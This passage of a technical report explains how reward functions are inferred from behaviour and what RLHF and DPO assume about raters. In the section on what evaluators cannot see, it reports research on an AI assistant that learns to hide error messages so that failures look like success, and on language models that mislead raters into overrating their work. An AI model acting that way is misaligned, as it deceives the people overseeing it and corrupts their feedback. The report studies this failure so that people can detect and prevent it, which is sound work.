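For the person in the two towns who tosses a coin each morning, the flat and lopsided rewards differ in how much more it is worth to be in A than in B. Suppose the analyst also watches this person while the road is closed. Neither action now affects the future, so the log-odds of setting out from A equal the immediate reward for leaving minus the immediate reward for staying. With the road open, the log-odds were zero, so this extra reward must have exactly offset 0.9 times the difference in value between the towns. Therefore

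value of A − value of B = (log-odds of setting out from A with the road closed) / 0.9

If the person still sets out half the time, the difference is 0 and the rewards are flat. If they set out 99.99% of the time, the log-odds are about 9, the difference is 10, and the rewards are lopsided. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their Theorem 2 covers two records of behaviour under the same reward function, made in different environments or with different discount factors. By their earlier formula, changing the value of each situation by some amount w(s) changes the rewards but not the behaviour. A change in the rewards stays hidden from both records only if it has this form in both environments:

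w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′) for every situation s and action a

The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. If the equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant across situations, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing. Records of behaviour from the two environments then either determine the reward function up to a constant or show that no single reward function fits both.

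If nothing fits the data, the analyst knows that an assumption is wrong. In the two towns, the analyst's assumptions require the log-odds of setting out from A and from B to add up to zero with the road closed, as they did with the road open. They would not add up to zero if the person tried to leave A 99.99% of the time and B 50% of the time. Perhaps the closure annoyed the person, or perhaps the decision model was wrong from the start. But this check does not catch every wrong assumption. If the closure made the walk out of A more pleasant by 1 and the walk out of B less pleasant by 1, the log-odds would still add up to zero, and the analyst would conclude that someone with flat rewards values A about 1.1 more than B.

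Observing someone with a different discount factor can help distinguish between possible rewards, just as observing behaviour on a different road can. Suppose a friend has the same likes as the person in the two towns but a discount factor of 0.5. The friend would leave A on 98% of mornings if the rewards were lopsided and on 50% if they were flat. This method assumes that an impatient person and a patient one want the same things, and it requires the analyst to know how patient each of them is.

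Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues turned it into an equivalent condition on a matrix, whose rank must be 2n − 1 for n situations. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an analyst can check whether a planned pair of environments meets the condition before collecting any behavioural data. In 100 randomly generated trials with 18 situations and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held for two grids of 100 squares that differed only in how often a move went astray. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can make a matrix appear to meet the condition when it doesn't, so Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin that grows with the size of the errors.

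People who always choose the best action reveal less in each environment, so the analyst needs more environments. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover everything about a person's values except their units and zero point. Binary search illustrates how so few can be enough. Suppose the person's best situation has value 1 and their worst has value 0, and they must choose between staying permanently in a third situation, C, and taking a ticket that leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. If they take the ticket, C is worth less than 0.5, and the next ticket offers the best situation with probability 0.25. Ten such choices determine the value of C to within a thousandth.

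This search assumes that the person never makes a mistake and believes the stated odds. Suppose C is worth 0.4, but the person turns down the first ticket by mistake. Every later answer will then lower the estimate, and the search will converge on 0.5. If an estimate ends up next to an early cut-off, that is a reason to repeat the early questions. Experimenters can also rarely change people's circumstances freely. Amin and Singh show that when an experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, a simple greedy algorithm comes close to the best possible choice.

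### What people cannot influence

Some values cannot be identified from behaviour, however many environments we observe. In the windy grid, for example, we could not tell from the agent's choices whether it enjoyed a north wind. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if some feature of the world changes in a way that depends only on its own past, no number of environments will identify the reward function, even up to a constant. This holds even if the feature behaves differently from one environment to the next and affects everything else. Examples include the weather, stock markets and, for most individuals, wars and the state of the economy, all of which people care about a great deal but cannot influence.

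The remedy is to restrict what the reward function can contain. Rolland and colleagues test this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. Without the restriction, two environments give a matrix of rank 552, but identification requires rank 799. They then assume that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. With this restriction, the two environments determine the weights exactly, leaving no free constant in the reward.

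The result depends heavily on this assumption. A manager who enjoys boom years for their own sake would behave exactly like one who does not, so no record could show that the list of three was too short. As with the wind, the difference would matter only to someone choosing the manager's surroundings, such as an adviser comparing a country that has frequent booms with a steadier one.

### Changes that affect only the future

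So far the analyst has known the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord infer it from how people respond to changes that affect only the future. In their example, a petrol station's customers collect points and exchange them for a reward at a certain threshold. One study found that customers buy more often as they approach the threshold. If a tank of petrol is worth the same today whatever the number of points on the card, customers must be buying faster because they are looking ahead. That assumption about the tank's value is an exclusion restriction, like Koopmans's assumption about rainfall.

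Let x₁ and x₂ be two situations in which option k has the same immediate reward, and set the reward of a reference option K to zero. Abbring and Daljord derive the condition

ln[p_k(x₁)/p_K(x₁)] − ln[p_k(x₂)/p_K(x₂)] = γ D (I − γT_K)⁻¹ m

The left-hand side is the observed difference in log-odds between the two situations. On the right, m lists −ln p_K for every situation, and (I − γT_K)⁻¹m gives the value of each situation. The row D = T_k(x₁) − T_K(x₁) − T_k(x₂) + T_K(x₂) measures how much more choosing k instead of K changes the transition probabilities in x₁ than in x₂. The discount factor γ is the only unknown.

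The discount factor appears twice in the condition, however, so the condition can have several solutions. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three situations and two options, the log-odds differ by 0.04. A discount factor of 0.34 fits because the prospects differ by about 0.12 and the person gives that difference about a third of its full weight. A discount factor of 0.95 also fits because a more patient person gives more weight to later periods, which in this example cancel most of the difference. About 0.04 remains, and the person gives it nearly full weight. The immediate reward of option k is 0.08 with the lower discount factor and 0.28 with the higher one, so ambiguity about the person's patience also makes their values ambiguous.

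Later work by the same economists with Fedor Iskhakov showed that the number of solutions cannot exceed the number of situations. If choosing the reference option next time would wipe out the effect of today's choice, as replacing an engine wipes out its wear, the right-hand side is a straight line in γ. Unless that line is flat, it meets the observed value at most once, so there is at most one solution.

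*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) narrows the set of possible discount factors further with assumptions about the shape of the reward function. For example, an economist might assume that a firm's reward never falls as its capital grows, or that each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. Each candidate discount factor implies a particular reward function, so the economist can discard every candidate whose reward function violates the assumption. But such assumptions also exclude some possible values in advance. Assuming that people never like a higher price, for instance, would exclude the values of anyone who buys expensive watches because they are expensive.

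The data can contradict these assumptions, unlike most of the earlier ones. For any record and any discount factor, some reward function fits if there is no exclusion restriction. With one restriction, there may be no discount factor between 0 and 1 that fits, and with two, there may be none that satisfies both. Either result shows that an assumption is false. But a false restriction may still have a solution. For example, if customers enjoy watching their points build up towards the prize, the analyst will mistake that enjoyment for patience.

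### Present bias

Many people prefer one apple today to two apples tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. A single discount factor cannot describe both preferences, so economists often use two. The person multiplies a reward by δ for each time step of delay, and multiplies all future rewards by a further factor b < 1. With b = 0.4 and δ close to 1, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8 apples today, so the person takes the one apple now. When both options are a year away, the two apples are worth about 0.8 and the one apple about 0.4, so the person prefers the two.

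An analyst might treat the long-run discount factor δ as part of what a person values and the present-bias factor b as a weakness, so separating the two is a natural way to try to distinguish values from errors. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) study whether choices can separate them. Assuming that people foresee their own future impatience, they show that two exclusion restrictions narrow the possible pairs (b, δ) to a finite set, except in special cases, and often to a single pair. The data must cover at least three periods, because two periods determine only the product bδ.

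In practice, the two numbers are hard to estimate separately. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people over three periods, with b = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities, but when they used samples, the estimates from 100 simulated datasets spread out along the curve bδ = 0.4. That curve also passes through b = 1 and δ = 0.4, which describes an impatient person with no present bias. The two numbers are interchangeable in all but one term of the conditions that identify them, so the data determine their product much more precisely than either number alone.

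Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for direct evidence of reversals, such as people who pay to restrict their own future choices. Someone who locks away their savings gives up flexibility for no immediate benefit, which makes sense if they expect to overspend.

Heidhues and Strack (2021) show in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that procrastination does not provide evidence about present bias. They study people who can do a task once before a deadline, with a net benefit that varies randomly from day to day. However patient a person is, the chance that they do the task on a given day, if they have not done it yet, rises towards the deadline. Any record with this rising pattern fits any values of b and δ, given a suitable distribution of benefits.

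Suppose people have two days to do a task. On the first day 30% do it, and on the second day half of the rest do. On the second day, people do the task if its net benefit is positive. On the first, they do it if the net benefit exceeds bδ, the weight they give to the next day's benefits, times what they expect to gain by waiting. Let the net benefit be above 1 on the best 30% of days, and between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, on another 20%. If the best days average 3, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, and perfectly patient people with bδ = 1 produce this record. If the best days average 6.3, waiting is worth about 2, and people with bδ = 0.5 produce the same record. An analyst who attributes the delay to weakness of will is therefore making an assumption about how much the task's net benefit varies from day to day.

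### Tasks with known goals

Another approach is to learn the decision model first, in tasks where the analyst already knows what the person wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They simulated people, some with systematic biases such as short-sightedness, moving around grids, and trained a neural network to predict the moves in grids with known rewards. They then froze the network and used it as the decision model to infer the rewards in new grids. In another version, without known rewards, they started by training the network to imitate a nearly optimal planner.

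A learned decision model led to better inferences than a wrongly assumed one. But the network only approximated planning, and the errors from this approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need to combine learning from data with built-in knowledge of human biases. There is still reason to keep trying to model biases, because Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human Irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one, provided that the analyst has the right model of the bias.

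In the snack example, a known-goal task can measure the guest's β but not a temptation towards cake. Suppose the guest chooses between two buttons, and the better one earns one more point than the other. A guest with β = 1 picks the better button 73% of the time and a guest with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time, so the game separates two explanations that the cake record could not. The guest with a temptation of 1.5 towards cake also picks the better button 73% of the time, because the buttons do not trigger the temptation. The analyst would then apply β = 1 to the snack choices and wrongly conclude that this guest likes cake better. To catch the mistake, the analyst would need a task with a known goal and a real temptation, such as earning points by leaving a cake uneaten.

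The game alone cannot identify the reversed guest. A guest with β = −1 usually picks the worse button, but so would someone who chose well and wanted to lose points. The game rules out a reversed guest who hates points only because the analyst assumes that people want the points, so calling the goal "known" is already an assumption about values.

### When the same person gives two answers

Suppose the analyst also observes the guest ordering a day ahead. At the table, the log-odds of cake are 1, as before. When ordering ahead, the guest picks cake 38% of the time, so the log-odds are −0.5. To keep the example simple, let β = 1 and ignore discounting over one day. Each choice may reflect both the guest's values and some influence specific to the occasion.

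| Explanation | Value of cake minus value of fruit | Pull at the table | Pull when ordering ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order shows the guest's values | −0.5 | 1.5 towards cake | None |
| The choice at the table shows them | 1 | None | 1.5 towards fruit |
| Both occasions distort the choice | 0.25 | 0.75 towards cake | 0.75 towards fruit |
| The value of the cake itself changes | 1 now, −0.5 tomorrow | None | None |

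The first two rows are the dieter and the cake lover who wants to seem virtuous. The last row involves no error. Perhaps the guest orders before a large lunch that will leave little appetite for cake.

If the cake's value stays the same, the two pulls must add up to 1.5. The second number therefore shows how much the occasion matters, which the first number could not. It does not show which occasion is closer to the guest's values.

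Economists have looked for welfare conclusions that hold despite this difficulty. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose a guest whose choices have no noise always eats cake at the table, always chooses fruit when ordering ahead, and never takes bread when either is available. The rule ranks both cake and fruit above bread but does not rank cake against fruit. Analysts therefore do not have to decide which occasion distorts the guest's choices, but they get no ranking in the cases that people argue about. Bernheim and Rangel also let analysts discard choices when other evidence shows a mistake, such as misreading the menu.

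Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, are more willing to infer errors from choices. A gambler who has just seen a run of heads may accept a lower payout to bet on tails, either because she wrongly believes tails is now more likely or because she enjoys seeing tails. If the analyst assumes that she cares about the money and not about which side lands up, her bets reveal the false belief, and the analyst can correct for it. Few people would object to that assumption. An equally uncontroversial one is harder to find for choices about cake, because people commonly value both enjoying food and being healthy.

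Records from many people allow a different approach, which Goldin and Reck (2020) develop in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. Suppose 73% of a canteen's customers take cake rather than fruit at the table, but only 38% would order cake a day ahead. If choosing at the table pushes some people towards cake and nobody away from it, then 38% choose cake on both occasions, 27% choose fruit on both, and 35% switch. If the people who choose consistently also choose what they prefer, then 58% of them (38 out of 65) prefer cake.

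Without a further assumption about the 35% who switch, the share of all customers who prefer cake could be anything from 38% to 73%. If switching were unrelated to preferences, the 58% would apply to everyone. But people who love cake and worry about their weight may be especially likely to switch, so the 58% may be wrong for them. The assumption that the occasion pushes people in only one direction is easier to check, because anyone who orders cake ahead and then takes fruit at the table contradicts it.

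### Normative assumptions

Each of these methods relies on an assumption about which behaviour expresses a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from their theorem that an AI needs normative assumptions of this kind.

Some normative assumptions are narrow. If we assume that a person's social security number cannot change what chocolate is worth, the whole effect in the anchoring experiment counts as an error. That assumption is hard to dispute, but it does not help separate values from errors in choices about cake made at the table and ahead of time.

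A broader assumption is that whatever people later regret was a mistake. If the guest regrets the cake on most evenings, this assumption favours the order placed a day ahead. But it requires regret to be a reliable guide to values, and a guest brought up to feel guilty about sweet food may regret a cake that was worth eating. Armstrong's proposal to build preferences from people's mental labels similarly requires the labels to be reliable.

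A weak assumption can also settle a decision. Suppose the host assumes only that the value of the cake is the same on both occasions and that neither occasion pulls the guest by more than 1. The choice at the table then implies that cake's value minus fruit's is between 0 and 2, and the order implies that it is between −1.5 and 0.5. The difference must therefore be between 0 and 0.5, so the host can serve cake without knowing which occasion was distorted or by how much.

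The conclusion depends on the limit. If the pulls can be as large as 1.2, the gap lies between −0.2 and 0.7, and fruit may be better. No gap fits both records if the limit is below 0.75, because the pulls have to add up to 1.5. But the host cannot use the records to choose between limits of 1 and 1.2, and that choice determines whether the host knows what to serve.

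## Assumptions built into the preference learning methods in use

Developers who train AI systems on human judgements make assumptions about the people judging. They seldom state these assumptions, because most are built into a standard formula.

### What comparisons identify

In the usual form of RLHF, a rater reads a prompt x and two responses to it, y and y′, and picks the better one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, set out the standard decision model, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

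P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β fixed at 1. Developers look for the reward function r that makes the recorded comparisons most probable.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one difference in reward, so unlimited comparisons determine the differences between responses to the same prompt. If raters prefer one response to another 73% of the time, its reward is about 1 higher. But adding a constant c(x) to the rewards of all responses to prompt x changes none of these differences, and raters never compare responses to different prompts. Unlimited comparisons on 10,000 prompts therefore leave 10,000 constants undetermined, one for each prompt.

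These free numbers do no harm in the usual next step. Developers adjust the AI's policy π to maximise

average of r̂(x, y) − α KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r̂ is the fitted reward function and π_ref is the AI before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and α sets the weight of the penalty for moving. (Hanneke and colleagues call this weight β, but this report already uses β for reliability.) Adding c(x) to the rewards changes the average reward by the same amount whatever the AI replies, so the best policy stays the same.

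The scale of the rewards does not cancel. If nothing else restricts the policy, the best one is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving α. Suppose the untrained AI gives response y 10% of the time and y′ 90% of the time, and raters prefer y by 73 to 27. With α = 1, the trained AI gives y only 23% of the time, and with α = 0.2, it gives y 94% of the time. Nothing in the comparisons determines which is better. Developers have to pick α by looking at the results.

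Whether the scale matters depends on how the reward is used. Hanneke and colleagues describe an alternative called best-of-N, in which the AI drafts N responses and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. The choice depends only on the order of the rewards, so their scale has no effect. With 16 drafts, the AI in the example returns y whenever at least one draft is y, which happens 81% of the time.

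Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the separate reward function and trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It still uses the Bradley-Terry model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r̂(x, y) = α ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The probability that y beats y′ then depends only on the policies π and π_ref, and training picks the π that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. With the same comparisons, the same α and a flexible enough AI, RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy. Any false assumption in RLHF's reward fitting is therefore also present in DPO, even though DPO never produces a reward function to inspect.

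### Noise levels and errors with a direction

The Bradley-Terry formula has no β, which amounts to assuming that every rater is equally reliable on every prompt. If reliability is constant but not equal to 1, the fitted rewards are all scaled by the same factor, and the choice of α can correct for this, but a single α cannot correct for a factor that varies between prompts.

Suppose raters compare jokes carefully, with β = 2, and medical answers in a hurry, with β = 0.5. The better response is really worth 1 more in both cases. Raters pick the better joke 88% of the time and the better medical answer 62% of the time, so the fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5. With α = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the trained AI gives the better joke 98% of the time and the better medical answer 73% of the time. Raters who were careful throughout but cared less about the medical answers could have produced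 the same comparisons. Showing the same pairs to several raters can reveal who is less reliable, but only if they all want the same things.

The formula also assumes that raters' errors are not systematic, so the chance that they pick the worse response depends only on how much worse it is. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. Their examples include framing effects, loss aversion and anchoring, which psychologists have documented at length. Tan and colleagues also doubt that adding the known biases to the model would be enough, since the list may miss an important one.

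Flattery can sway raters as the temptation of cake swayed the guest. Suppose a blunt, correct answer is worth 1 more to a rater than a flattering, wrong one, but flattery adds 1.5 to an answer's appeal at the moment of rating. The rater then picks the flattering answer 62% of the time, and the fitted model scores it 0.5 higher than the correct one.

Developers can test the Bradley-Terry formula because it requires log-odds to add. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. But the test can't detect a bias that adds a fixed amount to each response's appeal. The fitted function is then the true reward r plus the bias, and it reproduces every comparison.

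### One reward function for many raters

The reward function r(x, y) in the formula does not take the rater as an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects the comparisons but is not an input to the fitted function, such as the rater's identity, mood, instructions or income.

Their Theorem 3.1 shows that when hidden context is present and raters see every pair equally often, the fit ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

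Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each rater always chooses according to their own ranking.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The fitted rewards (with C set to 0) come from a condition in Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its actual win rates, but the rates against each opponent need not match. The model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time, which adds up to A's actual total of 120%. B gets the highest reward, so an AI trained on these rewards will prefer it, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

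B wins only because raters also compare A and B with C, which every rater thinks is worse than B. If raters only compared A with B, A would come first. By the same calculation, A also wins if raters compare C with each of the others less than half as often as they compare A with B. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the developers show, a choice that has nothing to do with anyone's values. Developers usually draw the responses from the AI they are training, so the AI's tendencies influence how its raters' votes are combined.

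Ranking B first can be right, depending on how strongly each group holds its preferences. Suppose a 60% majority values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.5. B then has a higher average value than A, 0.94 against 0.6. But if the majority values them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority at 0.8, 1 and 0.9, A has the higher average, 0.92 against 0.46. Both sets of values produce the same comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 3.4) that no method that uses only comparisons with hidden context can always rank responses by their average value.

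The fit ranks responses correctly, by their average value over all raters, if individual raters' deviations from those averages are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution for every response (Theorem 3.2). Ordinary disagreement about taste might come close to this, but the condition fails when one response matters far more to some people than the other responses do. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly high-income customers, including feedback on whether to mention a grant for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers a response's value by 0.1 for 80% of customers and raises it by 5 for the other 20%, the average value rises by 0.92. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the fitted reward for leaving it out is 1.39 higher.

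Raters who understand the system can also exploit it, because the fit treats false rankings as sincere. In the example with three responses, the majority can falsely rank B last. B's average then falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in a public dataset in which some raters had judged which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. They fitted one reward function to each half of the data and one to the whole. They then counted how often each function scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies.

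| Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both together, distributional and cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their remedy, distributional preference learning. It estimates a spread of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number, and scores the response by the low end. A harmful but helpful reply has a wide spread because the two groups of raters disagree about it. The method also detected the mixture without labels. One version attributed 47% of the variation in rewards to hidden context in the combined data, but only 11% and 23% in the separate halves.

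The experiment measured which responses the reward functions score higher, but did not train a chatbot on those functions. The remedy also makes assumptions. It treats the rewards of two responses as independent draws, although the same rater judges both, and one version assumes that the rewards are normally distributed. Since comparisons alone cannot determine average values, the estimated averages depend partly on these assumptions.

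A more direct approach gives each person their own reward function. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated firefighters and for simulated drivers choosing routes on a road network based on Shanghai's. The method starts from a list of named values, learns how strongly each action serves each value, and then learns the weight each agent gives to each value. This relaxes the assumption of one shared reward, but the analyst must know the list in advance and assume that people trade values off at a fixed rate. The drivers' weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. If the safest route were always the most comfortable too, for example, a driver's choices would determine only the combined weight on safety and comfort.

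### What evaluators cannot see

The standard formula applies r to the response or behaviour that actually occurred, but raters can only judge what they believe occurred. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that users rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it consulted.

If raters see everything that happens and are Boltzmann-rational, their comparisons determine the total reward of every possible sequence of events up to one shared constant, and therefore determine the best policy. Raters who see only part of what happens compare the total rewards they expect given their beliefs. The standard method then fits a function that measures how good the behaviour looks to them.

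In one published example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can switch off error messages, so a failed installation can leave the log empty. A rater who sees an empty log assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the assistant never having tried. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the rater, a hidden one −6, and not trying 0. An empty log then looks worth −6p. If p = 0.5, it looks worth −3, and the rater prefers it to a log with an error 88% of the time. The assistant therefore learns to hide errors, although this is worse for the rater. It would learn to report them only if p were above 5/6.

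Lang and colleagues define two ways that training on human ratings can fail. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes raters overestimate its behaviour more than the truly best policy would, and so looks better to them than that policy does. In overjustification, raters underestimate the AI's work less than they would underestimate the best policy's, but the AI does worse overall. For instance, an assistant might fill the log with details the user does not want, to prove that it finished the job. Their Theorem 4.5 covers cases where what happened fully determines what raters see. If a policy looks best to raters but is not, and the truly best policy does not look best to them, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They also extend this result to DPO.

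Laboratory results agree with the theory. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people with limited time or skill into overrating the models' answers and programs.

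If the analyst knew exactly what raters believed on seeing each log, much of the damage could be undone, but some ambiguity may remain. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose the rater considers both equally likely and values the log at 6. The data fit a value of 6 for both cases, but they also fit 2 for a success with messages on and 10 for a success with messages off. An AI trained on the second pair of values would switch the messages off. Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. The standard method never found the best policy. A method that took the beliefs into account found it in three tests, although in one of these the data did not, in theory, determine the answer, and they attributed the success to luck.

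Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré model a rater's beliefs as estimates of how strongly a few features are present. In the robot example, suppose the features are "grasping the ball" and "hovering in front of it". A rater who sees the misleading video estimates 0.8 for grasping and 0.2 for hovering, and gives a score of 8. The standard method would credit the 8 to hovering, which is what the hand actually did. With the rater's beliefs, the analyst instead gets an equation:

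0.8 × (value of grasping) + 0.2 × (value of hovering) = 8

One equation cannot determine two values. If the rater also sees a side view that clearly shows the hand hovering and scores it 0, then hovering must be worth 0 and grasping 10. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs about the videos they see cover, in this linear sense, every combination of features that can occur.

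Nobody knows people's full list of features, but Lang and Forré show that a richer model can stand in for the true one if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, but they have not tested the idea. Even with such a model, researchers must still assume what the rater believes, because feedback that fits one pair of beliefs and values will also fit others. This was the case for the two drivers who disagreed about the risk of running out of fuel.

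### How far ahead people look

The standard method for learning from comparisons between two clips of behaviour assumes that raters judge each clip by its total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case where this seems wrong. An agent loses 1 for each step it takes to reach a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard model predicts that raters will split evenly, but most people would surely prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

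Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best available one. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, so their model predicts that 98% of raters prefer the first. In an experiment with paid online participants and a delivery game, the regret model predicted people's comparisons better than the standard one, and the policies trained with it tended to do better. The experiment covered a single game with simple rules. The model assumes that raters can recognise the best action, which is less plausible when the AI knows more than they do.

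They also show that even if people add up rewards, their comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined, however much data there is. In the game where each step costs 1, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes none of the comparisons between clips of equal length, but the best policy becomes avoiding the goal. If raters make no errors, comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes. Someone who always prefers winning a bet to not betting, and not betting to losing 10, might value the win at 9 or at 11, and a bet with equal chances of winning and losing is worth taking only if the value is 11. When each clip is a single step, the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor.

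Language models usually fall under the single-step case, because raters compare single replies. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, note that developers then train the AI with a discount factor of 0, as if nothing followed each reply. Whether this is a problem depends on whether raters consider later turns. Suppose a quick guess is worth 2 to a user now, while a clarifying question is worth 0 now but leads to an answer worth 5 in the next turn. A rater who judges only the current reply prefers the guess 88% of the time, and training teaches the AI to guess. A rater who looks ahead with a discount factor of 0.9 values the question at 4.5 and prefers it 92% of the time. This rater's comparisons already account for the next turn, so training with a discount factor of 0 gives the right result.

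If raters judge by regret, the standard preference learning method learns a function that scores the best action in every situation at 0 and every other action below 0. When used as a reward function, it has the same best policies as the true one, whatever the discount factor. This helps explain why the method often works although its model of raters seems wrong. However, fitted functions only approximate this one. If the best action in some situations scores above 0, an AI trained with a higher discount factor may seek those situations out.

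The free number for each prompt matters again when the AI plans whole conversations. The cancellation shown earlier relied on a fixed list of prompts, but in a conversation the AI influences what the user writes next. Suppose the fit happens to give the best reply to a complaint a score of 3 and the best reply to a thank-you a score of 0. No comparison could have determined these levels, and with a discount factor of 0 they make no difference. But if developers raise the discount factor to 0.9, the AI gains 2.7 by provoking a complaint instead of a thank-you.

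A similar assumption appears in maximum-entropy IRL, which learns from demonstrations. It gives each sequence of situations and actions a probability proportional to

(probability of the start) × (probabilities of the transitions) × exp(sum of the rewards f)

Cao and colleagues compare the model of behaviour used in many inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods with their own model of a person who looks ahead and gets a bonus for keeping choices random. The two match if the probability of taking action a in situation s is proportional to exp(f(s, a)), where f is the reward. This corresponds to every situation having the same value. Someone for whom all situations are equally good has no reason to plan, so they conclude that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted. If a student stays in school for the sake of what follows, such a method would infer that the student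 likes school better than leaving.

The criticism does not apply when outcomes are certain, the future is not discounted, and all sequences have the same start and length, because a person who plans ahead then also fits the formula. Each step multiplies the probability by exp(f + value of the next situation − value of the current one), and over the whole sequence all the values cancel except that of the starting situation.

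### Rating tasks and the rest of life

RLHF uses the same reward function r both to explain raters' choices and as the goal of training. It therefore assumes that people's choices in a rating task express what they want from an AI in use. But raters follow instructions, often choose on behalf of strangers, and do not live with the results. Tan and colleagues argue that current methods confuse judgements by one particular standard with preferences that take everything into account. Someone told to pick the less harmful of two replies is judging only harmfulness, and may well prefer the other reply.

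In the jailbreak results, the reward functions fitted to judgements of helpfulness and of harmlessness disagreed sharply about harmful replies, which illustrates how much the instructions to raters matter. Neither function shows what the raters wanted overall, because they were not asked for an overall judgement. A developer who combines the two sets of judgements in equal amounts decides, perhaps without noticing, how much harmlessness should count against helpfulness.

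Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as the situation requires, so no single reward function holds across contexts. They suggest training an AI to meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. Raters would then judge replies against the standards instead of giving their own preferences, but developers would still have to infer from those judgments whether a reply meets the standards, and careless or misinformed raters would still make that inference unreliable.

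### A checklist for auditing a method

The checks below can expose a false assumption but can't prove that an assumption is true. Some also rely on an assumption about values. For example, an analyst who pads out a response to test for a bias towards length must assume that the padding has no value to the reader.

| Question | Where the assumption enters | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the use depend on anything the comparisons leave free? | The number c(x) for each prompt, and the scale of r | Add a random number to the rewards for each prompt, or double all rewards, and see whether the trained policy changes |
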